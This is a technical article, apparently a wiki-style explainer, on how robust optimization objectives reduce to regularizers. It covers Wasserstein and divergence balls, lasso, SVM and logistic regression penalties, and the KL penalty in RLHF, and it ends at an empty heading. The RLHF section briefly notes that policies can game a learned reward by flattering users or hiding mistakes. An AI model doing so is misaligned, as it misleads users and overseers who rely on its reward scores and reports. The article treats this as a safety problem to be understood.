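# When robust alignment objectives reduce to ordinary regularizers

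## Robust objectives, regularizers and what it means for one to reduce to the other

A robust objective scores a decision by its worst outcome over a stated set of possibilities. A regularizer, or penalty, is a term added to an objective that worsens a decision's score based on some property of the decision, such as its size or its distance from a starting point. Solving for the worst outcome mathematically often turns a robust objective into the original objective plus a penalty that practitioners were already using. A proof of this equivalence is called a reduction. The first reductions, from the late 1990s, concerned least-squares regression. Later ones cover reinforcement learning, including the penalty that developers use when they train language models on human preferences.

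AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers often propose robust objectives because training data and measures of success are always somewhat wrong. If a proposed objective reduces to a penalty already in the training code, adopting it leaves the trained model unchanged, though it might still justify different beliefs about that model.

### Worst cases over a set

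Most machine learning minimizes an average. Let $\theta$ stand for the decision (the weights of a model, say), $Z$ for a data point, and $\ell(\theta, Z)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly $\theta$ does on $Z$. Nobody knows the true distribution of $Z$, so in practice one averages over a nominal distribution $P_0$, usually the one that gives each training example equal probability:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

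Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution with a set of them, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and minimizes the worst average over that set:

$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the idea of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many papers a newsvendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimization is closely related but doesn't use probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) distinguishes the two by what they optimize against: robust optimization restricts the data to a fixed set and optimizes against the worst data in it, while DRO optimizes against the worst distribution.

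Most ambiguity sets in current work are balls containing every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of $P_0$. When the radius is zero, the objective is the ordinary average, and it becomes more cautious as the radius grows.

The regularized alternative keeps the single distribution and adds a charge:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta, Z)] + c\,\Omega(\theta).$$

Two standard choices of $\Omega$ come from linear regression. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values. For a model with weights 3 and −4, the ridge penalty is 25 and the lasso penalty is 7, before multiplying by the strength $c$.

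### Three distances between distributions

The shape of an ambiguity set depends on the distance measure. For example, a nominal distribution $P$ might give two outcomes, A and B, probability 0.5 each, while an alternative $Q$ gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z Q(z) \ln \frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} = 0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19.$$

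Order matters here. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped the answer is about 0.22.

The chi-squared divergence is the variance, under the nominal distribution, of the ratio of new to old probability:

$$\chi^2(Q, P) = \sum_z P(z)\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)} - 1\right)^2 = 0.5\,(0.6)^2 + 0.5\,(-0.6)^2 = 0.36.$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving the probability mass of one distribution so that it becomes the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan $\gamma$ for carting one into the shape of the other:

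$$W(Q, P) = \min_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z') \sim \gamma}\,[\,d(Z, Z')\,],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points. To turn $P$ into $Q$ one has to move 0.3 of the mass from B to A. If A and B lie 1 apart the distance is 0.3, and if they lie 10 apart it is 3. KL and chi-squared come out the same either way, since neither takes any account of where A and B are.

If every data point shifts slightly, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is small, but the KL divergence is infinite because the new distribution puts mass where the old one had none. A KL or chi-squared ball around a training set therefore contains only reweightings of the training examples. Chen and Paschalidis think this restriction could hurt performance on new data. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over inputs outside the training set.

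### A learned reward and a leash

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to predict which response people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy $\pi$, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability. The reward model's score $\hat r(x, y)$ is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that nobody observes.

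The standard objective, which Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, sets out in lecture slides, also charges for drift from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\hat r / \beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start at 50% each and their proxy rewards differ by 1, $\beta = 1$ raises the higher-scoring response to 73%, and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99.995%.

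The penalty is there because the proxy is wrong in places, and searching for high scores tends to find responses that it overrates. Kuhn and colleagues note that different fields call this general effect the optimizer's curse, error maximization or overfitting. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses of equal true quality, with random errors of standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response will score about 3.2 above its true quality, even though it is no better than the others. Real errors are worse than random ones because human raters reward what looks right to them, so a policy can gain by flattering the user or hiding a mistake well. That makes proxy error a safety problem, since the score developers are watching goes up during training while behavior gets worse.

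The KL penalty is no longer universal. Lambert reports that 2026 training recipes for models that use tools omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert judges that rewards a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, are much less prone to this kind of over-optimization than reward models are.

### The step behind most reductions

Suppose there are only a few possible responses, so that a policy is a short list of probabilities $\pi$ and the rewards are a list $r$. The expected reward is the sum of the products, $\langle \pi, r \rangle$. Now let the true rewards be $r_0 + u$, where $r_0$ is the nominal estimate and $u$ is an error from some set $U$. Because the expression is linear in $r$, it splits, and the nominal part has no error in it:

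$$\min_{u \in U} \langle \pi, r_0 + u \rangle = \langle \pi, r_0 \rangle + \min_{u \in U} \langle \pi, u \rangle = \langle \pi, r_0 \rangle - \max_{u \in U} \langle -\pi, u \rangle.$$

The last term depends on the policy and the shape of the set, but not on $r_0$. It is the support function of $U$ evaluated at $-\pi$, and it is already a penalty.

When $U$ is a ball, $\|u\| \le \rho$, the penalty becomes $\rho \|\pi\|_*$, where

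$$\|\pi\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} \langle \pi, u \rangle$$

is the dual norm, the most that an error of size 1 can do to the score. The dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself. The largest-absolute-entry norm and the sum-of-absolute-entries norm are each other's duals.

The table compares three shapes of ball, all with radius 0.2, for two responses with nominal rewards 1.0 and 0.9. If the nominal rewards have no error, the best policy always gives the first response.

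| What the set allows | Dual norm of the policy | Worst case, always the first | Worst case, 50/50 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward off by up to 0.2 | Sum of the probabilities, always 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Always the first |
| Euclidean length of the error up to 0.2 | Euclidean length of the policy | 0.80 | 0.81 | First response 69% of the time |
| Absolute errors adding up to at most 0.2 | Largest single probability | 0.80 | 0.85 | 50/50 |

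The top row lets every reward be wrong by 0.2 independently. The penalty is then the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, even though this set contains the other two and sounds like the most cautious assumption. The other two sets limit the total error, so spreading probability over both responses reduces the penalty.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same identity for problems in which each action leads to a new state and further choices. When rewards are uncertain and the dynamics are known, the robust value is the ordinary value with a support function subtracted at every state. To recover two familiar penalties, entropy and the KL divergence, they have to let the set of possible rewards depend on the policy.

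The identity applies to more than rewards. An average loss is linear in the probabilities of the data points, so perturbing those probabilities while holding the losses fixed gives a penalty that depends on the losses.

### A hard radius and a price

So far the imagined adversary could choose any error inside the ball for free and none outside it. One can instead let the adversary choose any error at all, at a price that rises with its size. The tool for this is the convex conjugate. For a convex penalty $\Omega$ it is the function

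$$\Omega^*(\Delta) = \max_\pi \; \langle \pi, \Delta \rangle - \Omega(\pi).$$

Taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function, provided $\Omega$ is convex and meets a mild continuity condition. That means one can write the penalty itself as a maximum, $\Omega(\pi) = \max_\Delta \langle \pi, \Delta \rangle - \Omega^*(\Delta)$. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, substitute this into a regularized objective and obtain

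$$\max_\pi \; \langle \pi, r \rangle - \Omega(\pi) = \max_\pi \min_\Delta \; \langle \pi, r - \Delta \rangle + \Omega^*(\Delta).$$

On the right-hand side, an adversary lowers the rewards by $\Delta$ and incurs a penalty of $\Omega^*(\Delta)$. Any convex penalty on the policy, including the KL penalty, therefore corresponds to some such adversary.

The quadratic regularizer $\Omega(\pi) = \tfrac{c}{2}\|\pi\|^2$, with the Euclidean norm, gives a good check. The adversary's penalty for reducing the rewards by $\Delta$ is then $\Omega^*(\Delta) = \|\Delta\|^2 / 2c$, and its best choice is $\Delta = c\pi$. Suppose $c = 0.2$. Against the policy that always gives the first response, the adversary cuts that response's reward by 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The policy's net loss is therefore 0.1, which equals $\Omega(\pi)$. Against the 50/50 policy, the adversary chooses a smaller error, of length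 0.14. The hard ball is another special case, in which the adversary's penalty is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it.

That shrinking error is the main difference between the two versions. A hard radius fixes the size of the error and lets the implicit penalty weight vary from decision to decision, while a fixed penalty weight lets the size vary instead. The two versions agree at an optimum if they are matched using the multiplier from constrained optimization. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves this for a broad class of convex penalties, using the optimality conditions to determine the radius that corresponds to a given penalty weight. The penalty version is also somewhat easier to compute because, as the derivations in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) show, a hard radius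 adds an extra multiplier to solve for.

The coefficient on the divergence penalty that matches a given radius depends on the data. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, a proof by Kuhn and colleagues gives the matching coefficient as $\sqrt{V / 4\rho}$, where $V$ is the variance of the losses under the nominal distribution. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a variance of 0.25, the coefficient is 2.5. If training reduces the variance to 0.01, the coefficient for the same radius falls to 0.5. A coefficient that is tuned once and then held fixed therefore corresponds to a different radius as the variance changes.

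RLHF involves the same choice between setting a radius and setting a penalty coefficient, though there the radius limits how far the policy may move and does not directly limit the error in the reward. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step to stay near it. Later work mostly used a small fixed $\beta$. With a fixed $\beta$, how far the policy moves depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which is mostly an accident of how the developers trained that model. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, increasing the reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the policy's KL divergence from the reference from 0.11 to 0.33.

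### Four things that "reduces to" can mean

Papers use the word "equivalent" for results of quite different strength.

The strongest result is that the worst-case objective and the penalized objective have the same value for every decision, including bad ones. Training on the robust objective is then the same as training on the penalized one. The norm-ball identity above is an example. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) prove that this equality holds in linear regression for any norm penalty, as long as the errors in the data are measured in a way that fits the loss.

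Other reductions preserve only the optimal decision. The usual claim that the lasso is a robust regression is an example, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver acknowledge in a footnote. The worst case yields the unsquared length of the residuals plus $\rho$ times the sum of absolute weights, whereas the lasso squares the first term. The two problems share a solution if the lasso's strength equals $2\rho$ times the length of the residuals at that solution, as setting both derivatives to zero shows. With $\rho = 0.1$, the matching strength is 1 for residuals of length 5 and 10 for residuals of length 50. This is consistent with earlier work described by Chu, Lin and Toh (2024) in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, which found that the right strength for the lasso depends on the noise in the data, and that taking the square root of the average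 squared loss removes this dependence. A shared optimum is also less useful when training stops before reaching it, as it does for any large neural network.

A one-sided bound is weaker again. Kuhn and colleagues prove that over a chi-squared ball

$$\max_{P} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho V}.$$

If the losses are 0 and 1 with nominal probability 0.5 each, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. At $\rho = 0.36$ the bound and the true worst case are both 0.8. At $\rho = 4$ the bound is 1.5, which is higher than any possible loss. A low penalized loss still guarantees a low worst case, but minimizing the bound need not minimize the worst case, and the gap can be large. For one mismatched pair of loss and error set, Bertsimas and Copenhaver can only show that the penalty strength lies between $\rho$ and $\rho\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of data points. With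 10,000 points, these limits differ by a factor of 100. They also construct examples in which the robust problem and the penalized problem have no solution in common at any positive penalty strength.

The last kind is an approximation for a small radius. For bounded losses and most smooth divergences, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case equals the mean plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\rho V}$, plus an error that vanishes faster than $\sqrt{\rho}$. For KL the multiple is $\sqrt 2$. With the same two losses, a KL radius of 0.005 gives a worst case of 0.55, and the formula agrees to four decimal places. At a radius of 0.19 the true worst case is 0.80 and the formula gives 0.81. At 0.64 the true value is 0.99 and the formula gives 1.07, which is again impossible. The approximation explains the effect of a little robustness, but it is poor evidence about large shifts, which are usually why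 people want robustness.

### What is left to ask

When a robust objective has been proved to reduce to a regularized one, the regularized problem is usually easier to solve, as Chu and colleagues point out. They also cite two advantages of the robust form, its fit to the geometry of the data and the intuitive meaning of its radius. Bertsimas and Copenhaver add that the robust form identifies the perturbations a penalty protects against.

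Those claims are of two sorts and need separate tests. The first test is whether the robust description guarantees anything about the trained model that the penalty alone does not. Any such guarantee holds only if the truth lies inside the ambiguity set. The second is whether the description helps anyone understand or choose the penalty. A developer could start from a belief about which errors are likely and how large they are, and derive the penalty and its strength from that. But if the developer tries a few strengths, keeps the one that works best, and reads the ambiguity set off afterwards, the description may only rename a number found by trial and error.

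## Shifted inputs in linear models become norm penalties

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an input $x$ moves by $\delta$, the score $\langle w, x \rangle$ changes by $\langle w, \delta \rangle$. The largest change that a shift of a given size can cause is that size times the dual norm of the weights. All the exact reductions for linear models use this fact. They differ in which inputs the adversary may move, how a budget is shared among the shifts, and whether the loss reflects the full change in the score.

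### Errors in a table of data

Put the training data for a regression in a table $X$, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the targets in a list $y$. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the length of the residuals, $\|y - Xw\|_2$. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, supposed that the data contain errors of unknown but bounded size, and minimized the worst-case residual instead. Suppose the errors in $X$ form a second table $\Delta$, and the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm) is at most $\rho$. Then

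$$\max_{\Delta} \|y - (X + \Delta)w\|_2 = \|y - Xw\|_2 + \rho \|w\|_2.$$

The errors change the residuals by $\Delta w$, whose length is at most $\rho\|w\|_2$, so the worst case can't exceed the right-hand side. The adversary reaches this bound by enlarging every residual in proportion to its current size. If the same budget also covers errors in the targets, $\|w\|_2$ becomes $\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2 + 1}$, because a target acts like one more feature with a weight of −1. El Ghaoui and Lebret interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularization, the family that includes ridge regression, with a rigorous way to compute the penalty's strength.

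A single budget for the whole table gives a Euclidean penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each feature its own budget: the errors in column $j$ may have length up to $c_j$, whatever happens in the other columns. The worst case is then

$$\|y - Xw\|_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j|,$$

which is the lasso penalty with a separate strength for each feature. If the first column can be off by 2 and the second by 0.5, weights of 3 and −1 cost 6 and 0.5. A modeler who knows that one sensor is noisier than another can put that knowledge straight into the penalty.

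The robust form also explains the lasso's best-known property, that it sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues show that, in essence, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every allowed error. Let $u$ be the vector of residuals rescaled to length 1. By the optimality conditions, the weight on feature $j$ must be zero if the inner product of column $j$ with $u$ is strictly smaller than $c_j$ in absolute value. In that case, an error that uses only part of the budget could remove the column's correlation with the residuals.

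The limits on the column errors can also depend on each other. If a symmetric norm of the list of column errors must stay below a limit, the penalty is that limit times the dual norm of the coefficients. The Euclidean norm gives the Frobenius ball, and other norms give other norm penalties.

### A shared budget for a classifier

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier for labels $y = \pm 1$. Its margin on an example is $y(\langle w, x \rangle + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. Training minimizes the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, plus a norm penalty. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) derives the penalty from an adversary who can move the training inputs by a total distance of $c$, divided among them in any way. The worst total hinge loss is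 the ordinary total plus $c\|w\|_*$.

In the proof, the adversary uses the whole budget on one misclassified example. That example is already on the sloped part of the hinge, so each unit of movement adds the full $\|w\|_*$ to the loss. The argument therefore works only if every choice of weights misclassifies some example, which means that no linear classifier separates the data perfectly. If one does, some of the movement may fall on the flat part of the hinge, where it adds no loss. For example, suppose the data is a single example with a margin of 3, and the budget can lower the margin by 4. The margin falls to −1 and the loss rises to 2, but the penalty formula gives 4.

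This exception is common in practice. SVMs often use a kernel, a function that implicitly maps the inputs to a much larger set of features, and the popular Gaussian kernel always makes the data separable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that for those SVMs, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

Earlier robust classifiers gave each example its own budget. The smallest per-example set that contains the shared-budget set lets each of $m$ examples move by $c$, so the implied penalty can be as large as $mc\|w\|_*$. Xu and colleagues think this explains Trafalis and Gilbert's 2007 experimental finding that, under neutral noise, an ordinary norm-regularized classifier often beats one with per-example budgets. That seems plausible, because independent errors rarely all point in the most harmful direction.

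### The Wasserstein derivation

So far, the adversary has moved whole training points. A Wasserstein ball lets it move probability, so it can split one example's probability among several points. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives the corresponding penalty for logistic regression, whose loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) extends the approach to linear regression and SVMs. The proof below follows *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017), which covers many losses.

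Let the loss be $\ell(y\langle w, x \rangle)$, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit change in the margin $y\langle w, x \rangle$. For the hinge and logistic losses, $L = 1$. The adversary can move an input from $x$ to $x'$, a distance of $\|x - x'\|$, but cannot change labels. The type-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution the adversary can reach from the $n$ training examples by moving inputs an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

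The first step replaces the limit on movement with a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Duality for Wasserstein balls gives

$$\max_{W(Q, P_0) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_x \big[\ell(y_i\langle w, x\rangle) - \lambda\|x - x_i\|\big] \right\}.$$

A search over distributions has become a separate problem for each example: how far to move it when movement costs $\lambda$.

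Suppose first that $\lambda \ge L\|w\|_*$. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its margin by at most $\|w\|_* d$ and its loss by at most $L\|w\|_* d$, which is no more than the penalty $\lambda d$. The adversary therefore gains nothing by moving the input, and each bracket equals the ordinary loss.

Now suppose that $\lambda < L\|w\|_*$. The adversary moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, by $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance. If the loss becomes as steep as $L$ far out in that direction, each further unit of distance eventually raises the loss by more than the penalty $\lambda$. The bracket is then infinite, so no such $\lambda$ can be the minimizer.

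That leaves prices of at least $L\|w\|_*$, and the cheapest of these minimizes $\lambda\varepsilon$. The result is

$$\max_{W(Q, P_0) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle) + \varepsilon L \|w\|_*.$$

If a model has weights (3, −1) and a shift is measured by the largest change in any one feature, the dual norm is 3 + 1 = 4, and a radius of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the average loss. With 100 examples, the adversary has a total shift of 10 to distribute. It can apply all of it to one misclassified example, which lowers that example's margin by 40 and raises the average hinge loss by 0.4. It can get the same increase by moving a thousandth of that example's probability a thousand times as far. The penalty therefore protects against rare, very large errors as well as common, small ones.

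The result depends on all of these conditions. The score must be linear, because a neural network's response to a shift depends on where the input is, and only small-radius versions of the result carry over. The loss must be steepest at extreme scores, which rules out a loss capped at 1, since its worst case can't keep growing with $\varepsilon$. Inputs must also be free to take any value, unlike pixel values, which are limited to between 0 and 1. When either of the last two conditions fails, the proof still shows that the penalty is an upper bound, but computing the true worst case can be hard. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) describes robust logistic regression as intractable once the inputs must stay in a bounded region, though a decomposition algorithm can still be used.

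### If labels can move too

Letting the inputs shift but not the labels amounts to assuming that every training label is correct. Gao and colleagues defend this assumption for image benchmarks such as ImageNet, where they take the labels to be right. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call it untenable in most applications. It fits human preference data badly, since people often disagree about which of two responses is better.

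They therefore also solve the problem with a finite price $\kappa$ for flipping a label. A flip raises an example's logistic loss by exactly its margin, so the adversary targets the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently. The worst case becomes

$$\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\; y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \lambda\kappa),$$

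minimized over $\lambda \ge \|w\|_*$. The last term is absent from standard regularized logistic regression. Keep the weights (3, −1) and the radius 0.1, set $\kappa = 1$, and suppose that 5% of the examples have a margin of 6 and the rest are below 4. Flipping the confident 5% uses half the budget and adds 0.3 to the average loss. The other half, spent on moving inputs, adds 0.2. The total is 0.5, compared with 0.4 when labels are fixed. In Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' tests with 1,000 examples, the version with movable labels took 9.2 seconds to solve and ordinary regularized logistic regression took 4.2.

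In regression, the adversary can shift a target slightly instead of flipping it. If moving the target by one unit counts the same as moving the input by one unit, Gao and colleagues show that the penalty is $\varepsilon L \max(\|w\|_*, 1)$. When the dual norm of the weights is below 1, the adversary gains more by moving the targets than the inputs. The penalty is then constant, so it does not change a fit whose weights are already that small. Whether they are that small depends on the units of measurement, so rescaling the targets can switch the regularization on or off.

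### Moving every input a little

Much work on robustness uses a different adversary, one who can move every input by up to $\varepsilon$ but can't save up movement from one example to spend on another. Training against it goes by the name of adversarial training. For a loss that falls as the margin rises, the worst case is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

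The quantity $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ appears again, but now inside the loss. With weights of (3, −1) and a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, the adversary moves a positive example by (−0.1, +0.1). The change in the first feature lowers the score by 0.3 and the change in the second lowers it by 0.1, so the margin falls by 0.4. The effect on the loss depends on the example's original margin.

| Margin before the shift | Hinge loss before and after | Increase in hinge loss | Increase in logistic loss |
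|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0, 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

This adversary adds less loss, or none, on well-classified examples. If every margin is at least 1.4, it can't raise the hinge loss, while the type-1 Wasserstein adversary still adds 0.4 to the average loss.

The two objectives can lead to quite different weights. Suppose some weights classify every example correctly even after the shift. Doubling them doubles every shifted margin, so the adversarial logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, whereas an added norm penalty limits their growth. Adversarial training is therefore not equivalent to norm regularization even for a linear classifier, although the two behave alike when most examples are on the steep part of the loss.

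### What the order of the distance changes

Both adversaries belong to one family, defined by the type-$p$ Wasserstein distance. This distance averages the $p$-th power of the distances moved and then takes the $p$-th root, so long moves count for more at higher orders. Moving all of 100 examples by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 at every order. Moving just one of them by 10 gives a distance of 0.1 at type 1, 1 at type 2 and 10 at type infinity, which counts only the longest move. An adversary limited to a type-infinity distance of $\varepsilon$ can therefore move every input by up to $\varepsilon$.

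The order of the Wasserstein ball has to suit the loss. Squared error has no Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit, so its worst case under a type-1 ball is infinite. For example, if the weights have a dual norm of 4 and the ball has a radius of 0.1, moving a fraction $0.1/D$ of the probability by a distance $D$ adds roughly $(0.1/D)(4D)^2 = 1.6D$ to the average loss, and the adversary can make $D$ arbitrarily large.

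A type-2 ball fixes this. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Blanchet and colleagues with the equivalence for squared loss. With the targets held fixed, it reads

$$\max_{W_2(Q, P_0) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[(y - \langle w, x\rangle)^2] = \left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(y - \langle w, x\rangle)^2]} + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\right)^2.$$

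The penalty is added to the root-mean-square error before squaring. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_* = 0.4$, the average loss rises from 4 to 5.76 when the root-mean-square error is 2, and from 100 to 108.16 when it is 10. The same radius therefore adds more to the average loss on noisier data.

With Euclidean distance, this is El Ghaoui and Lebret's result again, because $n$ rows with root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ make a table with total error $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With the maximum norm, it gives the square-root lasso, the lasso with the residual length left unsquared. Xu and colleagues' column budgets give the same estimator when they are all equal, so two sets with different shapes can produce the same penalty.

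Chu and colleagues write the general pattern as $[(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell])^{1/r} + \varepsilon L(w)]^r$ for a ball of order $r$, where $L(w)$ is the penalty on the weights. Wu and colleagues found losses at every order, including powers of the hinge loss, that allow an exact reduction to a regularized problem when the score is linear and the labels are fixed, and proved that no others exist. Their results also cover measures other than the average loss, such as the average over the worst few percent of outcomes.

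### When the regression penalty is only a bound

For regression with errors in the data matrix, Bertsimas and Copenhaver determined when the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty for every choice of weights. They measure the residuals by a $p$-norm, which is the sum of absolute values for $p = 1$, the Euclidean length for $p = 2$ and the largest absolute value for $p = \infty$. The table gives their conditions for data with at least two examples. The penalties omit a constant that depends on the norms and sometimes on the number of examples.

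| What the adversary's limit applies to | Penalty on the weights | The penalty is exact when |
|---|---|---|
| The most the errors can change the residuals, in the loss's own norm, per unit of a chosen norm of the weights | The chosen norm | Always |
| The $q$-norm of all the entries together | The dual of the $q$-norm | $p$ is 1, $q$ or ∞ |
| A norm of the table's singular values, which describe how far it stretches vectors | The Euclidean norm | $p$ is 1, 2 or ∞ |
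| The $q$-norm of each example's row separately | The dual of the $q$-norm | $p$ is 1 or ∞ |

The first row is always exact because its limit is built from the loss. In the other rows a mismatch can arise, as a dataset with two examples shows. Suppose the loss is the Euclidean length of the residuals, and each entry of the data table can be off by a fixed amount, enough to add 1 to the absolute value of each residual. If the residuals are (5, 0), the worst case is (6, 1), with length 6.08. If they are (3, 4), it is (4, 5), with length 6.40. Both pairs start at length 5, so the increase depends on how the residuals are distributed, which a penalty on the weights alone cannot capture. The penalty formula gives $5 + \sqrt{2} \approx 6.41$ in both cases, which is correct only when the two residuals are equally large. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that, in general, the penalty formula for such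 mismatched cases is a strict upper bound for almost every set of residuals.

The last row of their table is adversarial training for regression, as *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also shows. Every absolute residual grows by $\rho\|w\|_*$. With absolute errors the growth simply adds up, and the result is an exact penalty. With squared errors the average loss becomes

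$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |r_i|^2 + 2\rho\|w\|_* \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |r_i| + \rho^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual on example $i$. The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the average absolute residual, so the effective strength of the penalty falls as the fit improves.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver extend the analysis to problems where the unknown is a table, and one of their results shows that the name "robust PCA" can mislead. Principal component analysis (PCA) approximates a table by a simpler one with few independent columns. Robust PCA, a popular variant, minimizes the sum of absolute errors plus the sum of the approximation's singular values. They prove that it is the worst-case version of a problem that already measured the misfit by absolute errors, and that it is not a worst-case version of ordinary PCA under any set of additive, linear errors.

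## Shifts in neural networks become gradient and consistency penalties

Unlike a linear model's slope, a neural network's slope changes from one input to the next, often within the range of shifts the adversary can make. A penalty computed only at the training points can't equal the worst case in general, because it doesn't measure the loss elsewhere in that range. It still approximates the worst case for small shifts and, in some problems, gives an upper bound.

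### The slope at the starting point

Let $z$ be whatever the adversary perturbs, such as an image or the model's weights, and let $\nabla \ell(z)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to it. For a small shift $\delta$, the loss is roughly $\ell(z) + \langle \nabla\ell(z), \delta\rangle$. That is linear in $\delta$, so the dual norm gives the maximum:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(z + \delta) \approx \ell(z) + \varepsilon \|\nabla \ell(z)\|_*.$$

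If the gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $h\varepsilon^2/2$ in either direction. Halving the radius $\varepsilon$ reduces this bound to a quarter of its size, while the penalty falls only by half.

Gao and colleagues prove a version for Wasserstein balls around a dataset, where the order of the ball determines how the gradients of different examples combine. Suppose four examples have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The penalty per unit of radius is their average, 2, for a type-infinity ball, and their root mean square, about 2.6, for a type-2 ball. For a type-1 ball, it is the largest norm, 5. The type-1 result holds only as the dataset grows, because the steepest slope may lie where there are no examples yet.

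The loss $1 - \cos z$ rises from 0 at $z = 0$ to 2 at $z = \pi$. With $h = 1$, the approximation is too high at one starting point and too low at the other.

| Radius | From $z = \pi/2$: formula, true worst case | From $z = 0$: formula, true worst case | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10, 1.10 | 0, 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.84 | 0, 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.00, 2.00 | 0, 1.99 | 4.5 |

Starting from $\pi/2$, the formula gives a loss above the maximum possible value. The underestimate from 0 is more worrying because the gradient there is zero, which makes the penalty zero at every radius, even though a shift of 3 raises the loss almost to its maximum.

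### Perturbed images

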